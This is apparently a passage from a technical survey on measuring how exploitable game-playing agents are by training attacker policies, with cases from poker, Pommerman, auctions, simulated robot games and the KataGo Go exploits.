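A lost game still contains information about how the game works. Besides the result, KataGo's network learns to predict the opponent's next move and which player will own each point on the board. These extra tasks, called auxiliary losses, train the parts of the network that choose moves. Wang and colleagues say the extra tasks helped an attacker that started with a random network and lost almost every game. Such predictions wouldn't help in the lock game, where knowing how a sequence failed doesn't reveal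 which one works.

In games with hidden information, an attacker can also use more information in training than it will have when it plays. During training, AlphaStar learns to estimate its chances of winning from the opponent's observations as well as its own, but it doesn't use this estimate when it plays. In a test against fixed opponents, agents trained with the opponent's information won 82% of games on average, compared with 22% for those trained without it. Adding a rule that strengthened the updates from stretches of play that went better than expected increased the win rate from 73% to 82%.

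An attacker can get its first wins by imitating other players' games. AlphaStar began by imitating 971,000 human games, and its developers found this data critical to good performance. They also penalised the agents during training for moving too far from human play. Such a penalty can keep an attacker away from a best response that looks nothing like human play.

*Zero-sum turn games using Q-learning* (2025) studies a related method for games too large to explore fully. It collects training games using a chosen set of policies, typically based on advice from expert players. The resulting player is guaranteed protection only against the policies in that set, and a better policy may still exist. An attacker trained on expert play has the same limitation, because its training may never include the odd-looking moves that would beat the victim most often.

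### Rewards before the end of the game

The most direct remedy is to reward the attacker for events during the game, such as capturing a piece or causing damage. These rewards are called dense, while a reward given only for the final result is called sparse. Unless the designer chooses the dense rewards carefully, the policy that maximizes them is not a best response.

Potential-based shaping avoids this problem. Bairamian, Marcotte and colleagues, whose own method comes up below, cite a 1999 paper on it by Ng, Harada and Russell. The designer gives each state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, which is higher in more promising states and zero when the game is over. A move from $s$ to $s'$ earns a bonus of

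$$F(s,s')=\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. Over a game of $T$ steps, the intermediate potentials cancel, leaving

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^tF(s_t,s_{t+1})=\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)=-\Phi(s_0)$$

The total bonus is the same for every policy, so the best policy doesn't change. In the lock game without discounting, the potential could be 0.1 for each correct move so far. The attacker then gets a bonus of 0.1 immediately after each correct move and loses all these bonuses when the game ends. Q-learning benefits because it updates its estimate after each step, before that loss. A policy-gradient method that evaluates each move only by the total reward up to the end of the game gets no help, because the loss cancels the bonus in that total.

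Bansal and colleagues used ordinary dense rewards, but only at first. They rewarded the robots for things like standing and moving towards the goal, because without these rewards the robots couldn't learn. If $s_t$ is the dense reward at step $t$ and $R$ is the reward for the result, the total reward was

$$r_t=\alpha_t s_t+(1-\alpha_t)\,\mathbf{1}[t=T]\,R$$

The weight $\alpha_t$ on the dense reward fell steadily to zero over the first 10–15% of training. Robots trained this way beat others that kept that reward throughout. Some sumo wrestlers that kept it learned only to stand and move to the centre. A two-legged robot earned 5 points for each step it stayed upright, so 400 steps of standing were worth as much, before discounting, as the difference between winning and losing.

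*Emergent Collective Intelligence from Massive-Agent Cooperation and Competition* (Chen, Tao and colleagues, 2023) compared several reward schedules in Lux, a game in which two teams gather resources and build cities. The agents trained in self-play, but the paper measured all of them against the same rival, the winner of an earlier competition. The dense reward was given for actions such as building and gathering fuel. An intermediate stage rewarded the final result, scaled by the square root of the difference in city tiles.

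| Rewards used in training | Win rate against the fixed rival |
|---|---|
| Win or loss only | About 0% |
| Dense only | About 50% |
| Dense, then win or loss | About 70% |
| Dense, then scaled result | 85% |
| Dense, then scaled result, then win or loss | Above 90% |

Here the dense reward was necessary to get started but held the agents back if it stayed.

*Reinforcement Learning* reports that standard methods couldn't learn fighting games well from wins and losses alone. It adds a reward for damage inflicted minus damage received, chosen so that the player who wins more often also gets more reward on average. This condition only compares the two players in a match, so it doesn't guarantee that the better of two attackers gets more reward against the same victim. An attacker that wins 60% of games by a wide margin could get more reward than one that wins 90% narrowly, so training on damage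 might favour the worse attacker.

The victim itself can supply the dense reward if the attacker has access to its value estimates. Bairamian, Marcotte and colleagues (2023), in *Minimax Exploiter*, gave the attacker a small bonus for moves that led to positions the frozen victim rated as bad for itself:

$$r'=r-\alpha\gamma\max_b Q_v(s',b)$$

Here $Q_v$ is the victim's estimate of its own score after action $b$, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the bonus, which doesn't apply once the game is over. In For Honor, a commercial fighting game, the measure was how many attackers in succession reached an 85% win rate. In 24 hours, this method produced 11 in every run, while two hand-designed dense rewards produced 9 in their best runs. After 100 hours, the count was 16, compared with 13 for attackers that used only wins and losses. The victims also learned between generations and differed between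 methods, so these counts are only a rough comparison of how well the attackers learned.

An attacker can lose by trusting the victim's estimates too much. In Connect 4, Bairamian and colleagues used a victim that searched only three moves ahead. An attacker that simply learned the opposite of the victim's estimates scored about −0.75. The same method worked well in tic-tac-toe, where the victim's estimates were exact. A victim's weaknesses are often in positions it misjudges, like the Go position that AlphaZero rated a certain win until it lost. In that position, a bonus based on AlphaZero's estimate would have pushed the attacker away from its winning plan.

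Bairamian and colleagues note that their reward may change which policy is best. Like potential-based shaping, it adds a bonus for the new position, but it doesn't subtract the one for the old position. Subtracting it would guarantee that the best policy stays the same.

### Rewarding randomness or novelty

Entropy regularisation, the bonus for random play mentioned earlier, stops an attacker from committing to a few moves too early. Its weight is often called the temperature, $\tau$. For a single choice between actions worth 1 and 0, the policy that maximises score plus bonus picks the worse action with probability

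$$\frac{1}{1+e^{1/\tau}}$$

At a temperature of 0.2, this costs 0.007 points on average. At a temperature of 1, it costs 0.27.

The cost can be far higher in a long game. In the ten-move lock, an attacker trained to perfection at a temperature of 0.2 wins with probability

$$\frac{e^{5}}{e^{5}+4^{10}-1}\approx 0.00014$$

because the bonus for playing more than a million losing sequences outweighs the reward for the one that wins. To win 90% of the time, the temperature has to be about 0.06 or lower. Always choosing the most likely move would still win at 0.2, but the correct first move is only 0.00014 more likely than the others, and no attacker could learn such a small difference reliably from samples. The temperature should therefore fall during training. Before the first win, the bonus only keeps play random, so it doesn't shorten the million-game wait.

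A novelty reward, by contrast, shrinks for actions the attacker has already tried often. *Multi-agent imitation learning with function approximation* (2026) compared this reward with uniformly random moves for collecting data that covers an opponent's possible best responses. Both quickly led to policies with zero exploitability in a short grid game, but only the novelty reward did so in a chain game that was harder to explore.

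How much novelty helps with the lock depends on what happens after a mistake. If the first wrong move ends the game, reaching a new position shows that the last move was right, so the attacker needs only tens of games. If the game always lasts ten moves, wrong moves lead to new positions too. Novelty then only helps the attacker avoid repeating failed sequences, which halves the average wait for a first win to about 524,000 games.

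### Misleading rewards in Pommerman

In Pommerman, a research game based on the video game Bomberman, early rewards can teach a player the wrong behavior. Four players move around an 11-by-11 board, either in two teams or all against all, and try to kill their opponents with bombs that explode ten steps after they are placed. A player has to use bombs to clear a path and win, but beginners mostly blow themselves up. Gao, Kartal and colleagues (2019) calculated in *On Hard Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* that a player moving at random after placing a bomb kills itself about 40% of the time from a typical starting position. At that rate, a player has less than a 2% chance of surviving eight bombs. In the worst case, a narrow corridor, only one of the $5^9$ (about 2 million) sequences of moves is safe.

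An attacker can therefore learn to avoid bombs before it learns to win with them. Gao, Kartal and colleagues trained PPO agents against opponents that never moved, with dense rewards for kills, clearing wood and exploring. After five days and 400,000 games, the agents had not won once. A best response to a motionless opponent must be very strong, so these agents' results gave about the loosest possible lower bound on how well it would do.

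When the program blocked moves that led to certain death, the agents learned to win. They then won about 70% of team games against SimpleAgent, the standard hand-written opponent, without having trained against it. Gao, Kartal and colleagues' rule never blocks an optimal move when the whole board is visible and bombs and opponents stay still, but in ordinary play it might. An attacker could switch off the rule once it has learned to survive.

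*Safer Deep RL with Shallow MCTS* (2019) instead had some agents imitate a player that searches a few moves ahead. Although this player was not an expert, imitating it helped the agents learn to use bombs safely and made learning more efficient. According to *Pommerman* (2018), which introduced the game, DQN and PPO needed both a dense reward and very large batches to learn to play well against SimpleAgent.

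The attacker can also be rewarded for an opponent's mistakes. If SimpleAgent blows itself up, the attacker gets the reward for a win whatever it was doing at the time. In *Skynet*, Gao, Hernandez-Leal and colleagues (2019) avoided this with a curriculum of opponents that never place bombs. The first stood still, and their agents won around 70% of games against it. The second moved at random while avoiding danger, and the agents never won more than 20%. Almost all the other games were draws with a reward of 0, which slowed learning.

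Gao, Hernandez-Leal and colleagues wanted an agent that could beat many opponents, so they regarded some wins over SimpleAgent as misleading. An agent that never places a bomb can win by standing diagonally to SimpleAgent and trapping it next to a bomb SimpleAgent placed, but this doesn't work on other opponents. An attacker used to measure how exploitable SimpleAgent is should look for these wins.

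## Testing the attacker on opponents whose best response is known

In games small enough for an exact calculation, researchers can also train an attacker and see how much of the exact answer it finds. This comparison is a calibration. The usual measure is the share of the victim's exploitability that the attacker recovers:

$$\text{share recovered}=\frac{u_1(a,\pi_2)-v_1^*}{\text{expl}(\pi_2)}$$

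An attacker with a share of 100% is a best response. Dividing the raw scores instead can make an attacker look much better than it is. Suppose a victim moving second in Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe loses 0.80 points per game to a best response and 0.70 to a trained attacker. The ratio is 88%, but the first player can expect 0.667 even against perfect play. The attacker gains only 0.033 of the 0.133 available above that, or 25%. Adding the scores from both seats avoids this problem because the game values cancel.

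Such calibrations are rare, partly because exact exploitability could once be computed only for very small games. Rudolph and colleagues list 24 earlier papers on learning in games with hidden information. Most of those that report exact exploitability use Leduc poker, which has 936 information states, and none uses a game with more than 24,576.

### Random play and simple poker players

Timbers and colleagues ran the most extensive calibration, using ISMCTS-BR, their attacker that combines tree search with a trained network. They trained each attacker for 100,000 steps of 2,048 examples each and averaged its score over the last five versions of the network.

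Timbers and colleagues first tested the attacker on opponents that chose uniformly at random among the legal moves. The attacker achieved 98% of the exact best-response value in Leduc, 95–97% in Goofspiel with four to six cards, 100% in Connect 4 and 90% in limit hold'em. In Scotland Yard, where detectives chase a hidden fugitive across a map, it achieved 96–99% on four small maps. The exact value is unknown for Go and for the full Scotland Yard map, so they assumed that a best response wins every game. The attacker reached 100% of that maximum in Go and 99% on the full map, so the assumption makes almost no difference.

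In the 2020 version of the paper, Timbers and colleagues report that their chess attacker drew about 10% of its games against an opponent that moved at random. This is an easy test because most sensible policies beat random play.

They also tested the attacker on poker players that follow one simple rule whatever cards they hold. In the no-limit game, players could only fold, call, bet the size of the pot, or bet everything.

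| Game | Always folds | Always raises | Calls or raises at random | Always calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leduc | 100% | 99% | 100% | 99% |
| Limit hold'em | 100% | 89% | 94% | 97% |
| No-limit hold'em | 100% | 77% | 95% | 99% |

The 77% and 95% in the last row are probably too low. Timbers and colleagues didn't have the exact exploitability of those two victims, so they divided by 50 big blinds per hand, the approximate exploitability of a player that always calls. The argument behind that figure gives only an upper limit for the two victims. If their true exploitability is lower, the attacker recovered a larger share of it.

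Two versions of the same method can have different blind spots. The 2020 and 2022 papers both include limit hold'em results against a player that always calls and one that acts at random:

| Victim | ISMCTS-BR, 2020 | ISMCTS-BR, 2022 | Local best response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always calls | 69% | 97% | 99% |
| Acts at random | 99% | 90% | 65% |

The later version did much better against the first victim and worse against the second. Local best response, the shallow search with a hand-written rule, did best against the caller because its rule assumes the victim will call to the end. Running all three and keeping the highest score would have recovered 99% in both cases.

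The 2020 experiments also show that using a neural network can weaken the attacker. Against random play in Leduc, Timbers and colleagues' attacker recovered 99.6% when it stored its estimates in a table, but 85.9% when it used a network instead. In Liar's Dice the figures were 97% and 94%. These games are tiny, so a lack of memory or too many positions to visit can't explain the shortfall.

The same paper compares an attacker trained against a particular victim with a near-equilibrium policy, which is a strong player in general. The victim was an agent trained with A2C, a policy-gradient method, and it was even more exploitable than random play. In Leduc, the near-equilibrium policy won about 30% of what a best response would win from this agent, while the trained attacker won 93%.

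### Opponents close to an equilibrium

A player that always raises makes the same mistake in every hand, so an attacker doesn't have to search for it. For a harder test, Timbers and colleagues used CFR+, an algorithm that approaches an equilibrium through repeated passes over the whole game. They stopped it after ten passes, while its policies still had weaknesses. ISMCTS-BR recovered 99.9%, 95.7% and 99.5% in Goofspiel with four, five and six cards, and between 94.9% and 99.9% on the small Scotland Yard maps.

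One victim can be harder to attack than another with nearly the same exploitability. In Leduc, a CFR+ policy after seven passes has an exploitability of 1.01, and a player that always folds has an exploitability of 1. The attacker's training curves showed that the CFR+ policy was harder to exploit. Stopping the attacker's training early could have made the CFR+ policy look much less exploitable than the player that always folds.

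After more than ten passes, the attacker's result remained close to the exact value, but the percentages became unstable. If the attacker falls short by $d$ and the victim's exploitability is $E$, the share recovered is

$$1-\frac{d}{E}$$

An attacker that falls 0.01 short of the best response achieves 99% of $E$ when $E$ is 1, but only 50% when $E$ is 0.02. When $E$ is below 0.01, the percentage is negative. Sampling error also distorts the percentage more when $E$ is small, so near an equilibrium the shortfall in points is more informative than the percentage.

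In *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach for Finding Non-Exploitable Strategies*, Ding, Su and colleagues (2022) trained DQN attackers against exact equilibrium policies in two small, randomly generated games. One game had three states, three actions per player and three moves, and the other had six of each. After 30,000 training games, the attacker scored 0.26 in the smaller game, where a best response would score 0.29, and 0.04 in the larger one, where a best response would score 0.13.

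Each figure comes from 1,000 games, and individual results varied enough that the standard errors are about 0.03 and 0.04. The smaller shortfall could be chance, and the larger one is about two standard errors. But Ding and colleagues took each score from the highest point of a smoothed training curve, which tends to overstate the attacker's performance, so the real shortfalls may be larger.

An equilibrium victim is also a poor test of an attacker's ability to find weaknesses, because the victim has none. In rock-paper-scissors, every policy scores zero on average against the equilibrium policy, so an attacker that always plays rock would pass the test. That attacker would still lose on average to the victim in the earlier example, which plays too much rock and paper.

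### An auction with one bid per game

The most detailed recent calibration is in *How Much Due Diligence Before You Bid?* (Naboulsi, 2026), which models a company takeover as a sealed-bid auction between two bidders who do not know the company's value. Each receives a noisy signal of the value and submits one bid. The higher bidder pays its bid and gets the company. Each player's score is its own profit minus the other's, which makes the game zero-sum.

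The calibration game had five possible values and six possible bids. Naboulsi computed an equilibrium and mixed it with random bidding in different proportions to produce victims of known exploitability. Five PPO attackers with different random seeds then trained against each victim from each seat. The final scores came from 20,000 test games.

| Exact exploitability | Attackers' average estimate | Share recovered |
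|---|---|---|
| 0.900 | 0.903 | 100% |
| 0.043 | 0.039 | 91% |
| 0.020 | 0.011 | 55% |
| 0.0037 | 0.001 | 27% |

The estimate in the first row is slightly above the true value, which only sampling error can explain. The error in points never exceeds 0.009, but the share falls from 100% to 27%. Naboulsi concludes that the estimates are reliable down to an exploitability of about 0.04. Sampling error is about 0.01, so below 0.04 the attackers miss real gains that could have been detected in the test games.

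The attackers underestimate exploitability more when each bidder receives more signals. They estimated an exploitability of 0.05 as 0.039 with one signal and 0.028 with three. They had smaller relative errors on more exploitable victims, estimating 0.184 as 0.157 and 0.966 as 0.942. Naboulsi considers estimates with three signals reliable only down to about 0.10.

These results provide little evidence about games with longer sequences of moves, because each player makes only one decision. The attacker gets a score immediately after every bid, so it never needs several correct moves in a row to benefit. It has only five information states with one signal and 125 with three. The victims were also easy to learn from, because mixing in random bids spread their mistakes across every situation. A trained program may instead play well almost everywhere and have one serious weakness in positions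 that rarely come up.

Naboulsi then applied the method to an auction with eight signals, where each bidder has 1.68 million information states and an exact calculation is impossible. The estimated exploitability was 0.999 for random bidding and 0.071 for a naive bidder, which bids its best guess of the company's value and ignores that the winner has usually guessed too high. The method detected no exploitability in bidders trained with PPO and a related method, which Naboulsi takes to mean that their exploitability is below about 0.04.

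That limit comes from the one-signal game. With three signals it is already 0.10, above the naive bidder's estimate, so the trained bidders may be no less exploitable than the naive one. Naboulsi also doubled the attackers' training and widened their networks, which didn't change the estimates for the random and naive bidders. But the attackers could already exploit both, so the check doesn't show whether a stronger attacker would have found a way to exploit the trained bidders. In an even smaller auction, the sampling error didn't grow as the number of signals rose from one to four, but sampling error measures the precision of the final score, not how much the attacker missed.

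*AlphaExploitem*, another recent paper with exact reference values, tests an agent that adapts to many opponents instead of training against a single frozen one. The agent's winnings can fall short of the best-response score because, unlike an attacker trained on one victim, it must use some hands to work out how its opponent plays.

### Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe and Abrupt Dark Hex

Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe and 3-by-3 Abrupt Dark Hex, the abrupt version of hidden Hex, would be much harder calibration tests because they have millions of information states and players make several moves per game. Before exp-a-spiel made exact calculations practical for these games, Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues (2022) trained DQN attackers in both for *A Unified Approach to Reinforcement Learning*. Their main victim was trained with magnetic mirror descent, a policy-gradient method that keeps the policy close to a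 reference policy.

Each attacker used the default settings, trained for 10 million steps and then played 2,000 test games, half from each seat. A win counted 1 and a loss −1, so these scores are lower bounds on exploitability as defined earlier:

| Victim | Abrupt Dark Hex | Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe |
|---|---|---|
| Plays the first legal move | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Plays at random | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| PPO, default settings | 1.00 | 0.90 |
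| Neural fictitious self-play | 0.59 | 0.78 |
| Magnetic mirror descent | 0.20 | 0.15 |

Where the attackers scored 1.00, they found a best response, at least to two decimal places, because no policy can do better than win every game. For the other victims, the table doesn't show how far the attackers fell short of a best response. The standard error of 0.01 in the last row covers only the variation among five victims trained from different seeds. If the attackers missed the same weakness in all five, every score would be too low, but the standard error could still be small.

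Rudolph and colleagues later trained their own victims by magnetic mirror descent and report exploitabilities of about 0.14 in Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe and 0.20 in Abrupt Dark Hex. Their paper introduces exact calculations for both games, but they call these figures approximate and don't explain how they obtained them. They give the figures only to show that their version of the algorithm reproduces the earlier results, which were also approximate. So the figures don't show that the DQN attackers had found almost all of the exploitability.

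Even if the figures were exact, we couldn't calculate the fraction recovered from the two papers, because their victims were different. Sokota and colleagues trained theirs without telling them which moves were legal. If a victim chose an illegal move, it received a small penalty and a random legal move was played instead. The victims in the later paper could choose only legal moves.

With few resources, someone could run the missing experiment by training an attacker against a saved victim and running the exact calculation on the same victim. Suitable test policies are easy to produce. After 512 rounds of exact fictitious play, Rudolph and colleagues measured an exploitability of 0.10 in Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe and 0.19 in Abrupt Dark Hex. The best equilibrium-finding algorithms brought both figures below 0.001. Policies saved along the way would give a range of known values between those levels.

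### PSRO and its learned responses

The same benchmark includes PSRO, the population method described earlier, which depends on trained attackers. Rudolph and colleagues used DQN to train its responses and calculated the exact exploitability of the final mixtures. They first tried 50 combinations of settings for each of seven algorithms in five games, with three seeds each. They then reran the best five combinations with ten new seeds.

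PSRO did badly in most of the games, so it was tested again with about 20 times as many training games for each response. The table gives the exploitability of the final policies across 50 combinations of settings. A tenth of the combinations had lower exploitability than the "best tenth" figure.

| Game | Best tenth, 125–8,000 games per response | Best tenth, 2,500–160,000 games | Median, 125–8,000 games | Median, 2,500–160,000 games |
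|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abrupt Dark Hex | 0.75 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Dark Hex | 0.72 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Abrupt Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe | 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe | 0.79 | 0.88 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

An exploitability of 1.00 means that a best response wins every game from both seats. These figures measure the population's final mixture, which can be highly exploitable even when every response is perfect. In the earlier game with three strategies, for example, adding an exact best response doubled the exploitability. The high figures therefore don't establish that the DQN responses were poor, even though longer training didn't help.

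Training each response for longer may also have left too few rounds within the budget of 10 million steps per run. If a game takes ten steps, the budget allows a million games, enough for at most six responses trained for 160,000 games each. The final mixture could then have been worse even if the individual responses were better.

In ordinary Dark Hex, where the first player can always win, some PSRO runs reached an equilibrium. The first player's policy in those runs must have beaten every possible reply, so learned responses were sometimes good enough to find a perfect policy. Naboulsi gave PSRO exact best responses instead of learned ones, and it reached exploitabilities of 0.003 to 0.008 in four small auctions. PSRO therefore works well with exact responses in one-move games, but nobody has reported the same test in the board games.

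To measure the DQN responses directly, you would save the mixture each one trained against, calculate the exact best-response score against that mixture, and compare it with the score the response achieved.

### Slumbot

When the exact best response is unknown, a better result from another method can still show that an attacker missed something. This happened with Slumbot, the strong no-limit hold'em program that Lisý and Bowling had tested with local best response. Timbers and colleagues trained ISMCTS-BR against Slumbot with the four types of action listed earlier, and it won 1,259 thousandths of a big blind per hand.

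| Attacker | Actions allowed | When it could bet | Winnings per hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local best response | Fold or call | Never | 522 |
| Local best response | 56 bet sizes | All rounds | 763 |
| ISMCTS-BR | Four types | All rounds | 1,259 |
| Local best response | 56 bet sizes | Last two rounds | 3,763 |
| Local best response | Four types | Last two rounds | 4,020 |

A player that folds every hand loses 500 in one seat and 1,000 in the other, an average of 750. Slumbot would have lost less to the trained attacker by folding every hand, so the attacker's result of 1,259 looks impressive on its own.

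But a shallow search with a hand-written rule won more than three times as much as ISMCTS-BR when Lisý and Bowling didn't let it bet until the third betting round. If the opponents in the two tests were equally exploitable, ISMCTS-BR won at most 31% of what was available, and probably less, because 4,020 is only a lower bound on that amount.

ISMCTS-BR could also have checked or called in the first two rounds and then used the same four types of action, so a lack of options doesn't explain the difference. ISMCTS-BR may have learned to take the smaller profits from betting early and never learned how much more it could win by waiting, but Timbers and colleagues don't test this explanation. They suggest that the restriction on early betting, which relies on knowledge of poker, was important to local best response's success.

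The opponents were not identical, however. Lisý and Bowling played the original 2016 Slumbot. Timbers and colleagues played a reconstruction, which combined data files from Slumbot's author, Eric Jackson, with newer code and the settings Jackson thought closest to the 2016 version. If ISMCTS-BR recovered 90% of the reconstruction's exploitability, that exploitability would be about 1,400, roughly a third of what local best response won from the original. This is possible, and running local best response on the reconstruction would have settled it, but Timbers and colleagues report no such test.

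Results against the simple poker players had suggested the opposite ranking. Against the no-limit player that calls or raises at random, ISMCTS-BR won 47.9 big blinds per hand, while the best local-best-response result was 24.4. Against the player that always calls, the two methods were almost level, at 49.7 and 49.0. ISMCTS-BR recovered at least 77% against every simple opponent in no-limit hold'em but less than a third against a strong program in the same game, unless the reconstructed program was far less exploitable than the original.

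## What trained attackers found and missed in simulated robot games and Go

The comparison that raised doubts about the attack on Slumbot also works in simulated robot games and Go. If an ordinary opponent, another trained attacker or a simple script scores higher against the same victim, the attacker is not a best response. If none of the policies tried scores higher, the attacker may be a best response, but an untried policy might still score higher.

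Tseng, McLean and colleagues point out in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024) that a policy wins half its games against itself. So an attacker that wins less than half its games against the victim is not a best response, because a copy of the victim would do better. This holds if a draw counts as half a win and either the game is symmetric or the players take each seat equally often. An attacker that wins 97% of its games can't be far from a best response.

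### Winning by falling over

Gleave and colleagues attacked simulated robots that Bansal and colleagues had trained in self-play for between 680 million and 1.36 billion steps. Gleave's team trained each attacker with PPO for 20 million steps, less than 3% as many as its victim. This took about eight hours on four processor cores. The attacker got a reward only at the end of each game, positive for a win and negative for a loss or a draw. The team trained five attackers against each victim, each with a different random seed. The win rates below are for the best of the five, over 1,000 games.

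In You Shall Not Pass, a two-legged runner tries to reach a finish line and a blocker tries to stop it. The blocker that had trained alongside the runner won 47% of games. The attacker, playing as the blocker, won 86%. It stayed on the ground in a contorted position, and the runner fell over without touching it.

If a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, replacing the blocker with the attacker raised the score from −0.06 to 0.72. This gain of 0.78 is a lower bound on one of the two bracketed terms in the NashConv formula. The other term can't be negative, so the exploitability of the runner and blocker as a pair is at least 0.39. We can't calculate a figure for the runner alone because the two players have different roles and nobody knows the value of the game.

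To find out how the attacker won, Gleave and colleagues masked the runner, replacing its view of the opponent with a fixed, typical starting position. The masked runner did worse against the ordinary blocker, which won 78% of games, but beat the attacker 99% of the time. The attacker had therefore been winning by affecting what the runner saw rather than by getting in its way. Unfamiliarity doesn't explain the result, since opponents that moved at random or not at all each won less than 1% of games against the normal runner.

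The masked runner also shows that an attacker can succeed against one victim and fail against a similar one. Against the masked runner, the ordinary blocker scores 78% and the attacker 1%, so a policy that did very well against the unmasked runner is far from a best response to the masked one.

### Sumo

In Sumo Humans, two-legged robots wrestle on a round platform, and a player that falls over loses. The attacker can't win by lying down, so it learned to kneel in the centre of the ring. One of the three victims fell over in 88% of games while trying to tackle it. Against the other two victims, the attackers won only 62% and 45% of games, and Gleave and colleagues report that existing opponents from Bansal and colleagues' collection won more often. So both attackers fail the test, even though each was the best of five attackers.

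Training counted draws as failures, just like losses, so these attackers fell short of the goal they had trained for. The existing opponents had at least 34 times as much training and had learned to wrestle. A kneeling attacker would have to give up a stable position that already wins about half its games and learn to fight standing up, and it would probably lose many games while learning. This is the same kind of trap as settling for the draw in the lock game, though nobody has tested whether it explains the Sumo results.

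Attackers did much worse in Sumo Ants, the same game with four-legged bodies. Gleave and colleagues suggest that these victims are less vulnerable because they see less of the opponent. An attacker controls 15 of the numbers a four-legged victim observes, compared with 24 in the two-legged version. But the attackers also did worse than existing opponents, so their low win rates partly reflect weak attackers and are not good evidence of strong victims.

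Retraining the runner in You Shall Not Pass revealed another weakness that the original attacker hadn't used. After the runner practised against that attacker, the attacker's win rate fell from 87% to about 10%. New attackers then trained against the improved runner and won at least as often as the original attacker had at first. They lay flat on the ground and tripped the runner. They could also beat the original runner, so it already had this weakness before retraining.

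### Later attacks on the same robots

Bui, Mai and Nguyen (2022), in *Imitating Opponent to Win*, trained a second network to imitate the victim and gave the attacker that network's prediction of the victim's next action. They also rewarded the attacker for lowering the victim's reward, an idea from an earlier attack by Guo and colleagues. The table gives win rates over 1,000 games against the victims released by Bansal and colleagues. The last column shows results for the better of two versions of the new method.

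| Game | Existing opponent | Gleave and colleagues' method, rerun | Guo and colleagues' method | Imitation method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kick and Defend (a penalty shoot-out) | 28% | 48% | 80% | 89% |
| You Shall Not Pass | 38% | 56% | 68% | 67% |
| Sumo Humans | 7% | 22% | 36% | 73% |
| Sumo Ants | 39% | 10% | 2% | 3% |

The table shows that the rerun attackers were not best responses in any of the four games. In Sumo Humans, the imitation method won more than three times as often as the rerun attacker against the same victim.

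Comparing the table with the original paper is riskier. The rerun attacker won 56% of games in You Shall Not Pass, but the original won 86%. The collection contains only one trained runner for this game, so a different choice of victim shouldn't explain the gap. The ordinary blocker doesn't learn, so it should have won about as often in both papers, but it won 47% of games in one and 38% in the other. With 1,000 games each, chance would rarely produce a difference that large. Something else about the set-up must have differed, so we can't use the 86% to show that the later attackers missed something.

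Gleave and colleagues and Bui and colleagues may have used different rules for the Sumo games. Bansal and colleagues had counted a game as a draw if a player fell before its opponent touched it. Gleave and colleagues changed this to a loss for the player who fell, because otherwise an attacker could not win by making the victim fall over on its own. But Bui and colleagues say their victims could easily draw by jumping to the ground without touching the opponent, which suggests they used the older rule. Under that rule, the kneeling trick would often produce a draw.

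The ranking in Sumo Ants also depends on how draws are counted. The later attackers win or draw the largest share of games, about 81% compared with 56% for the existing opponent. But with draws worth 0, the existing opponent scores highest at −0.05, followed by the later attackers at about −0.17 and the rerun attacker at −0.49. None of these players is a best response, because the game is symmetric and a copy of the victim would score 0. A training curve that leveled off at −0.17 would not have shown that the victim's own policy was a better choice.

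### KataGo passes too early

In Go, players take turns placing stones on a grid, and the player who controls more of the board wins. A player captures a connected group of the opponent's stones by filling every empty point next to it. The game ends when both players pass. Wang and colleagues attacked the strongest KataGo network of 2022. They estimate that without search it plays like a weak professional, and that with more than about 128 search visits per move it plays better than any human.

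The first attacker used a much smaller network than KataGo, with 6 blocks of layers instead of 40, and 600 visits per move. It trained against six versions of KataGo in turn, all without search, moving on to the next when it won more than half its games. By the end of training, it won 1,047 of 1,048 games against the strongest version without search. Training took about 20 GPU-days (days of computation on one V100, a data-centre chip), or 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo.

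The attacker won by getting KataGo to pass. It took one corner of the board and scattered stones through the area KataGo controlled. KataGo passed without capturing those stones, the attacker passed too, and the game ended. As in Timbers and colleagues' attack on AlphaZero, dead stones stayed on the board for scoring, and an area containing both colours' stones counted for neither player. In a sample of 250 games, KataGo's network typically predicted a win by about 135 points just before KataGo lost by 86.

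Wang and colleagues switched off KataGo's options for human-style play and used rules that were among the most common in its training. This counts against the objection that KataGo was merely playing politely, as a human would in a won position.

A win rate of 99.9% is practically indistinguishable from a best response, but the attacker's success was specific to the final victim. Its win rate against the oldest of the six versions was above 90% for much of training but had fallen to about 22% by the end. That is far worse than random play, since an opponent that plays random legal moves wins every game when that version plays without search.

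### The patch and the ring

Wang and colleagues then patched KataGo so that it could pass only when all its remaining moves were inside territory no opponent could take. The attacker lost all 1,000 games against the patched program. The patch barely changed KataGo's ordinary strength, since the patched version won 46% of games against the original, both with and without search.

The patch created a new weakness. In some positions, whoever moves first in a corner loses stones there, so both players should leave it alone. The patch forced KataGo to move there, and it lost its stones. An attacker that started training from an early KataGo network learned to exploit this weakness consistently, but lost to KataGo without the patch.

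An attacker that started from random weights found a different exploit, which works with or without the patch. The attacker places a small group of stones that looks dead and lures KataGo into surrounding it with a ring of stones. It then slowly surrounds the ring from outside and captures it. In one game, the attacker set up the inner group on move 20, started to surround the ring on move 74 and made escape impossible on move 189. Human beginners can see the danger, but KataGo usually rates its chance of winning above 99% until shortly before the capture, often until the last move.

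The curriculum had 28 stages. The first 11 used successively stronger KataGo networks without search, and the rest used the strongest network with search, doubling from 2 to 131,072 visits. The attacker moved to the next stage when its win rate passed 50%, or 75% once the victim was searching.

For a long time, training appeared to be failing against a victim that used substantial search. At about 220 million training steps, the attacker could beat the patched KataGo when KataGo played without search. It did so by capturing large groups, most of which weren't rings, but it almost never won when KataGo used 4,096 visits. The ring exploit became dominant at around 270 million steps, but the attacker still struggled against search until nearly 500 million. The table gives its win rate against the patched KataGo with 4,096 visits at several points in training.

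| Attacker's training (GPU-days) | Share of KataGo's training | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| About 160 | 1% | Near 0% |
| 750 | 4.7% | 65% |
| 1,206 | 7.6% | 94% |
| 2,223 | 14% | 96% |

Someone who stopped after 160 GPU-days, eight times what the passing attacker had needed, would have found no weakness at 4,096 visits. Tseng and colleagues later estimated that KataGo's training had used more computation than Wang and colleagues thought, which lowers the attacker's final total from 14% to 10% of KataGo's.

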